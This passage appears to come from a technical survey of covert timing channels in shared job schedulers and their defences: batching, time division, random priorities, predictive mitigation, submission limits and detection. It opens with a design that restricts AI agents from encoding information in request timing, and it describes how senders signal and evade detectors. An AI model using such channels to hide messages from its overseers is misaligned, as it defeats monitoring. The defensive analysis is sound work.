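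*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that gives each agent only the abilities its task requires. An agent could still encode information in the intervals between its requests, in whether it makes a request at all, or in the size or wording of its output. To limit these channels, the design allocates processor time in controlled slices, sends outgoing requests in fixed time windows and caps their rate. Zhao and colleagues expect these measures to make the channels slow and easier to monitor, but not to eliminate them.

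AgenticOS is a conceptual design, and the paper reports no measurements of how much information would leak. Fixed windows hide the exact time of a request, but an outside observer could still see whether a window contained one. With ten-second windows, this could leak up to 360 bits an hour unless the system fills empty windows with dummy requests.

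## Reducing the leak and what it costs

A signal can pass through a queue only if the sender's load affects the receiver, the receiver can observe the effect, and the timing is precise enough to read. Reserved slots, hard quotas and separate machines remove the sender's influence. Hiding the queue and restricting probe jobs limit what the receiver can observe. Running jobs in batches, randomising their order and releasing results at set times all make the timing less precise.

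All of these defences have a drawback, usually added delay. No work-conserving scheduler can give full privacy, so *Scheduling with privacy constraints* (Kadloor, 2014) derives two policies that sometimes leave the processor idle: accumulate-and-serve and proportional time division. Both let the operator choose how much delay to accept.

### Collecting jobs into batches

Accumulate-and-serve holds every new job until the end of a fixed period, T. The scheduler then runs all of one tenant's jobs from that period, followed by all of the next tenant's, while new jobs collect for the next batch. If a batch finishes early, the processor idles until the period ends.

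A job's place in the batch depends on how many jobs each tenant submitted, but not on when other tenants' jobs arrived. An observer can therefore learn at most each tenant's total for the period. Kadloor and colleagues prove a guarantee by supposing that the observer already knows these totals, in which case its probes add nothing. If the observer wants to count another tenant's jobs in each interval of length c, its mean squared error is at least

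1 − c/T

times the error of someone who never probes and always guesses the average.

Suppose a tenant submits an average of five one-minute jobs every ten minutes, at random times, and the observer wants to know how many were submitted in each two-minute interval. Always guessing the average, one, gives a mean squared error of 1. With T = 10 minutes, the observer may learn that a batch contained five jobs, but each job is equally likely to have arrived in any of the five intervals. The number in one interval then has a variance of 5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8, so learning the batch total reduces the mean squared error by only 20 percent.

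The guarantee gives no protection if the observer only wants ten-minute totals, because c/T is then 1. To keep the error for hourly counts at 80 percent, T would have to be five hours. Batching also does little to protect a tenant that submits jobs on a regular schedule. If a team always submits its jobs on the hour, an observer who knows the total also knows the times.

A cooperating sender can encode its message in the number of jobs it submits per batch. With one-minute jobs and T = 10 minutes, it can submit zero to nine jobs and leave room for one probe from the receiver. If the receiver's jobs run after the sender's, the receiver can tell which of the ten numbers the sender chose from the probe's place in the batch. That is 3.3 bits per batch, or about 20 bits an hour, compared with 49 under first come, first served (FCFS). If the receiver's jobs run first, the receiver learns nothing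 from them as long as every batch finishes on time. An operator who knows which tenant to distrust can therefore run that tenant's jobs first.

### Reserving slots by measured use

Proportional time division removes most of the sender's influence. As under strict time-division scheduling, each slot belongs to one tenant and stays empty if that tenant has no job. The tenants start with equal numbers of slots. At the end of every period L, the scheduler calculates each tenant's job submission rate and assigns the next period's slots at random in proportion to those rates. A tenant that has submitted 9 of every 13 jobs gets each slot with probability 9/13.

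Because the assignment depends only on the measured rates, the same proof applies, and the observer's error is at least 1 − c/L of its maximum. With c = 2 and L = 10, that is again 80 percent. But a longer L doesn't increase the average delay once the rates have settled, so an operator can set L to a whole day. The error for hourly counts is then at least 96 percent of its maximum.

This policy works badly for tenants whose needs change. A tenant that has submitted few jobs for months has few slots when a deadline arrives, and its jobs wait until the measured rates reflect its new demand. Tenants can also claim more slots by submitting useless jobs. A deliberate sender could do this to reduce the receiver's share of the slots, but the share changes only once per period, and the random assignment makes small changes hard to see.

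### The cost in delay

Kadloor and colleagues compare the policies for two users whose jobs each take one unit of time and arrive at random. One user's load is 0.2 and the other's is 0.45, so the total load λ is 0.65. Delay here means the time from submission to completion, including the unit spent running. Under FCFS, the mean is

1 + λ/(2(1 − λ)) ≈ 1.9.

Under strict time division with *m* users, a user with load λᵢ has a mean delay of

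1 + m/2 + m²λᵢ/(2(1 − mλᵢ)).

This gives 2.7 for the light user and 11 for the busy one, or 8.4 averaged over all jobs. The busy user does badly because it needs 45 percent of the machine but owns only half, so its slots are 90 percent full.

Under proportional time division, the mean over all jobs is

1 + 1/(2(1 − λ)) + (m − 1)/(1 − λ) ≈ 5.3.

The formula printed for accumulate-and-serve can't be right. It gives a delay of 1 on a nearly empty machine, but the paper puts the limit at 1 + T/2, which agrees with the steps of the proof. A job waits T/2 on average for its batch to start and λT/2 for other jobs in the batch, then takes one unit to run. With T = 10, the total is 9.25, and jobs left over from earlier batches add about 0.2.

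The same queueing equations give the delay for each user separately:

| Policy | All jobs | Light user | Busy user | Observer's error for c = 2, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Strict time division | 8.4 | 2.7 | 11.0 | 100% |
| Proportional time division, L = 10 | 5.3 | 8.9 | 3.7 | At least 80% |
| Accumulate-and-serve, T = 10, light user first | 9.4 | 7.2 | 10.4 | At least 80% |

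Proportional time division improves on strict time division only for the busy user. The light user waits more than three times as long as before, because it now has fewer than a third of the slots and they come at irregular intervals. The average of 5.3 does not reflect this increase, and the light user may well need privacy most.

If the loads are steady and the operator knows them, a fixed split does better than either form of time division. Suppose the operator permanently divides the machine into two slower ones, with 31 percent of the capacity for the light user and 69 percent for the busy one. The standard single-queue formula then gives a mean delay of 3.9 over all jobs, with no leak. Measuring the rates is worthwhile only when nobody knows them in advance.

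The ranking also changes with the number of tenants. On a nearly idle machine with ten tenants, strict time division gives a mean delay of 6 and proportional time division gives 10.5. Accumulate-and-serve with T = 10 gives 6 for any number of tenants.

### Privacy only for tenants who want it

These policies reduce performance for every tenant, including those who don't need privacy. Beams, Kannan and Angel (2021), in *Packet scheduling with optional client privacy*, propose indifferent-first scheduling for network switches, which limits the performance loss to users who ask for privacy. In each slot, the scheduler serves ordinary users first, using any work-conserving rule. If no ordinary user has anything waiting, it picks a private user at random, regardless of whether that user has anything to send, and leaves the slot idle if not.

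Under the new scheduler, a private user's activity never affects anyone else's delay. In a simulation, the correlation between the victim's traffic and the attacker's delays was 0.52 under first come, first served and 0.001 under the new scheduler. Ordinary users also waited less than under first come, first served, because private users no longer competed with them. Private users waited longer than ordinary ones but less than under proportional time division. The operator has to limit ordinary users' rates, because otherwise those users can starve the private ones.

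Hiding the size and absence of messages increased traffic to about four and a half times the original in one five-minute recording. The user sent and received about 20 megabytes of real data. Padding every packet to the same size raised this to 38 megabytes, and dummy packets added another 51. The dummies were necessary because existing switches can't idle on command. A batch scheduler can, so it wouldn't need dummy jobs, but it would still have to hide how long each job ran. It could keep the machine reserved until the job's time limit, but this would waste most of the reservation on a cluster like Anvil, where jobs usually finish long before their limits.

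An optional private mode protects an unwitting victim but doesn't stop a covert channel, because a deliberate sender would remain an ordinary user. To block such a sender, the operator has to decide who runs in private mode. Private users can still observe ordinary users' load through delays in their own jobs.

### Random delays and random priorities

A patient receiver can get around a defence that adds a random delay to every job. Suppose the sender can delay a probe by one minute, and the operator tries to hide this by adding an exponentially distributed delay that averages ten minutes. About one probe in ten will start within a minute if the sender is idle, but none will if the sender is active. A receiver who sees no such start in 46 probes can be 99 percent sure that the sender is active. The defence also delays every legitimate job by ten minutes on average.

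A receiver with only one attempt is easier to stop, but the average added delay still has to be many times the timing difference it hides, as Sun and Xiao found on model servers.

TimeDice, the scheduler designed by Yoon and colleagues, randomises the order of work instead. It is meant for real-time systems, where each group of programs has a budget of processor time in every period, such as 10 milliseconds in every 100. Normally the highest-priority group with budget left runs first. About once a millisecond, TimeDice lists the groups that could run next without making any higher-priority group miss its budget, and picks one at random. Groups with a lot of budget left and little time to use it are more likely to be picked. TimeDice can also leave the processor idle.

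Yoon and colleagues tested TimeDice on a system with a sender, a receiver and three other groups. At 40 percent load, it cut the share of bits that the receiver read correctly from 98.62 to 57.49 percent, where guessing would give 50. For a receiver that used machine learning to analyse exactly when it had run, the share fell from 98.99 to 60.32 percent.

The channel remains more open than these figures suggest, because the measured capacity fell only from about 0.8 or 0.9 bits per reading to 0.1 or 0.2. A single guess that is right 57 percent of the time carries less than 0.02 bits, so the exact response times hold much more information than the guesses. With a reading every 150 milliseconds, a 128-bit key that once took about 20 seconds to send would take between one and a half and three minutes. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend TimeDice for information that loses its value faster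 than the channel can carry it.

In a ten-hour benchmark, average response times rose by up to 34 percent. The increase was larger on a small self-driving car, where the steering program's average response time rose from 10.6 to 23.2 milliseconds, though it still met its 50-millisecond deadline. Choosing which group to run took 0.17 percent of processor time with five groups and 2.3 percent with 20. The method depends on known budgets and frequent interruptions, so it doesn't transfer directly to a cluster where jobs run for hours without a break.

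### Releasing results on a schedule

Predictive mitigation limits the total leak by controlling when results come out. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) places a component called a mitigator between a system and its users. The mitigator predicts when each result will be ready and holds it until then. If a result is late, the mitigator switches to a slower schedule.

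Suppose the mitigator predicts that every result will take one second. As long as all results are ready by then, their release times reveal nothing about how long the work took. When a result is late, the mitigator doubles the prediction to two seconds, then to four after the next late result. The observer learns only which results were late. Identifying one late result among M takes about log₂(M + 1) bits, and after a few doublings the prediction exceeds the longest possible running time, so no more results are late. The total leak therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of results.

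Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extend the method to services that handle several types of request, with a separate prediction for each type. A type that misses its prediction more than *l* times starts to follow a slower schedule based on all the misses in the system. The leak in bits is at most

log₂(M + 1) × [(R − 1)(l + 1) + log₂(W + 1) + 1],

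where R is the number of types and W is the longest possible running time. The researchers tested this on a web page that needed 49 requests, with *l* = 5 and W = 300 seconds. The limits on the leak below come from the formula:

| How they grouped the requests | Types | Most that 100,000 requests can leak | Time to load the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| By server | 2 | About 250 bits | Nearly tripled |
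| By server and kind of file | 7 | About 750 bits | About 30% longer |
| By individual address | 49 | About 4,900 bits | About 30% longer |

Using seven types was almost as fast as using 49 and leaked less than a sixth as much. Zhang and colleagues give a rounder limit of 850 bits for this setting, less than a hundredth of a bit per request.

On a job queue, the method would delay results much more because waits vary so widely. Suppose a cluster treats all jobs as one type, starts with a prediction of one minute and never takes longer than a day. The formula limits the leak from a receiver's first 1,000 probes to at most about 115 bits, too few for a 128-bit key. But a single busy day could push the prediction past 17 hours, and from then on every job would take that long to return a result, even on an empty cluster. If the operator reset the prediction each week to avoid this, the limit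 would start over each time and more bits could leak to the receiver.

Holding back results also fails if a job can check the time while it runs. A probe can write its start time into its output, and the receiver can read it there, however late the output arrives. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) describes a system that gives programs inside a cloud an artificial, deterministic view of time and uses mitigators to pace what leaves the cloud. Many ordinary batch jobs would need changes to run this way, because they use the real time to write logs, check certificates or measure their own performance.

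### What an operator can change without a new scheduler

Most operators can't replace their scheduler, but they can change how tenants share it. The most thorough option is to give separate machines to each trust group, a set of tenants who are allowed to see each other's activity. This removes the signals between groups that come from waiting, placement and shared hardware. Activity can still leak through delays in a shared control plane, and through changes in fair-share scores if the groups share one set of records. Separate queues on shared machines achieve much less, because a full machine delays jobs from every queue.

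Giving users separate machines adds about as much delay as reserving slots for them. Splitting the machine in the earlier example into two equal halves gives the two users mean delays of 2.7 and 11, the same as strict time division. Placement rules such as Double-Dip's add less delay, but they reduce sharing without eliminating it.

Hard quotas have a similar effect on waits within one cluster, but they don't remove the signals from placement and shared hardware. Lending unused quota brings the waiting signal back, so groups that handle secrets should neither lend nor borrow quota.

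Submission limits restrict both the sender and the receiver. If each tenant can have at most three jobs waiting, a sender can choose among only four queue lengths, so each reading carries at most two bits. If each tenant can submit only one job every ten minutes, the receiver gets six readings an hour, so the rate can't exceed 12 bits an hour if queue length is the only signal. Kadloor and colleagues suggest limiting how often users submit jobs and setting a minimum job size, which would stop attacks that use frequent tiny probes, but they warn that both measures add delay or waste capacity. Honest users with many short jobs would have to bundle them. The limits also have to apply to people rather than accounts, or a tenant can avoid them by opening more accounts.

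Coarser status reports reduce the storage channel with almost no loss of computing time. A page that shows only "quiet", "busy" or "full" and updates once an hour gives at most 1.6 bits an hour, compared with 240 for an exact queue length between 0 and 15 read every minute. Showing exact values an hour late, but still updating them every minute, leaves the rate at 240 bits an hour. Hiding the queue altogether, with a setting such as Slurm's PrivateData, still lets tenants see how long their own jobs wait.

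Fixed start times blur small differences in waiting, as polling does, but over a longer interval. If jobs start only on the hour, a receiver who can tell only whether a probe job started at the next hour learns at most one bit an hour from each probe. The receiver learns nothing from the probe if each tenant has reserved room at every start. On a lightly loaded cluster, this schedule makes jobs wait an extra half hour on average. Letting users book their own start times doesn't help in the same way, because the list of free times shows when other tenants have booked.

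Spare capacity also weakens signals that depend on waiting. Beams and colleagues could easily detect web browsing through a home router, but not through a fast data-centre switch. There, the attacker had to send 8 gigabits a second over a 10-gigabit link to tell whether a victim sending 3 gigabits a second was active.

### Looking for unusual submissions

An operator can also check the job records for signs of the channel. A receiver submits a series of small, regular jobs that do no useful work, and a sender's load may rise and fall in step with them. Unlike either tenant, the operator can see both patterns and compare them.

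Honest users produce similar patterns, however. Monitoring scripts submit small jobs at regular intervals, and bursts of identical jobs are common, for example on Jean Zay. Suppose an operator screens 1,000 tenants a day with a rule that flags 1 percent of the honest ones. If one tenant is signalling and the rule always flags it, the operator gets about eleven alarms a day, ten of them false.

A careful attacker can make detection harder by imitating an honest group. Sun and Xiao show that if an attacker's requests match those of real customers in everything except content, any rule that ignores content must block both equally often. Their argument concerns model servers, where the secret is in the text. On a job queue, the timing carries the message, so copying an honest tenant's submission pattern limits what the attacker can send. But if honest tenants submit at random times, an encrypted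 message can look equally random.

False alarms matter less if the response is mild. The operator can move a flagged tenant to dedicated machines or reserved slots for a few days instead of suspending it. This closes the channel if there was one and causes an innocent tenant only some delay.

### The old bandwidth thresholds

In the 1980s, the US government's criteria for secure computer systems set rough limits on the speed of covert channels. They treated rates above 100 bits a second as high, because many computer terminals then ran at about that speed. Rates below one bit a second were acceptable in most settings, and the criteria advised that systems be able to record the use of channels faster than one bit every ten seconds.

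These thresholds are a poor guide for job queues today. One bit every ten seconds is 360 bits an hour, more than seven times the capacity of an FCFS queue of one-minute jobs. By this standard, an operator wouldn't need to log a channel that could send a 512-bit key overnight. A more useful test is whether the channel can carry more bits before the secret expires than the operator can tolerate losing.

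### The defences compared

| Defence | Signal it reduces | What can still get through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machines for each trust group | Waiting, placement and shared hardware | Delays in a shared control plane, shared usage records | Idle machines, longer queues for busy groups |
| Strict time division or hard quotas | Effect of other tenants' load on waits | Placement and shared hardware | Unused capacity; mean delay of 8.4 instead of 1.9 in the two-user example |
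| Proportional time division | Short-term changes in load | Slow changes in each tenant's share | Mean delay of 5.3; light or irregular users wait longest |
| Accumulate-and-serve | Arrival times within a batch | The total for each batch | Mean delay of 9.4 with T = 10 |
| Indifferent-first scheduling | All effects of private users on others' delays | Ordinary users' activity, including a deliberate sender's | Longer waits for private users; padding |
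| Random priorities (TimeDice) | Precision of response times | 0.1 to 0.2 bits per reading | Average response up to 34% slower in the benchmark, more than doubled for one program on the car |
| Predictive mitigation | Exact completion times | A total that grows with the logarithm of the number of results | About 30% more latency on a web page, far more on a variable queue |
| Submission limits | Size of the sender's changes, number of probes | A slower signal | Inconvenient for users with many short jobs |
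| Coarse status reports | Displayed queue length | The tenant's own waits | Users can't plan as well |
| Fixed start times | Small differences in waiting | Whether a job made the next start | Half the interval between starts, on average |
| Detection | Crude or heavy signalling | Signals that resemble honest work | False alarms and staff time |
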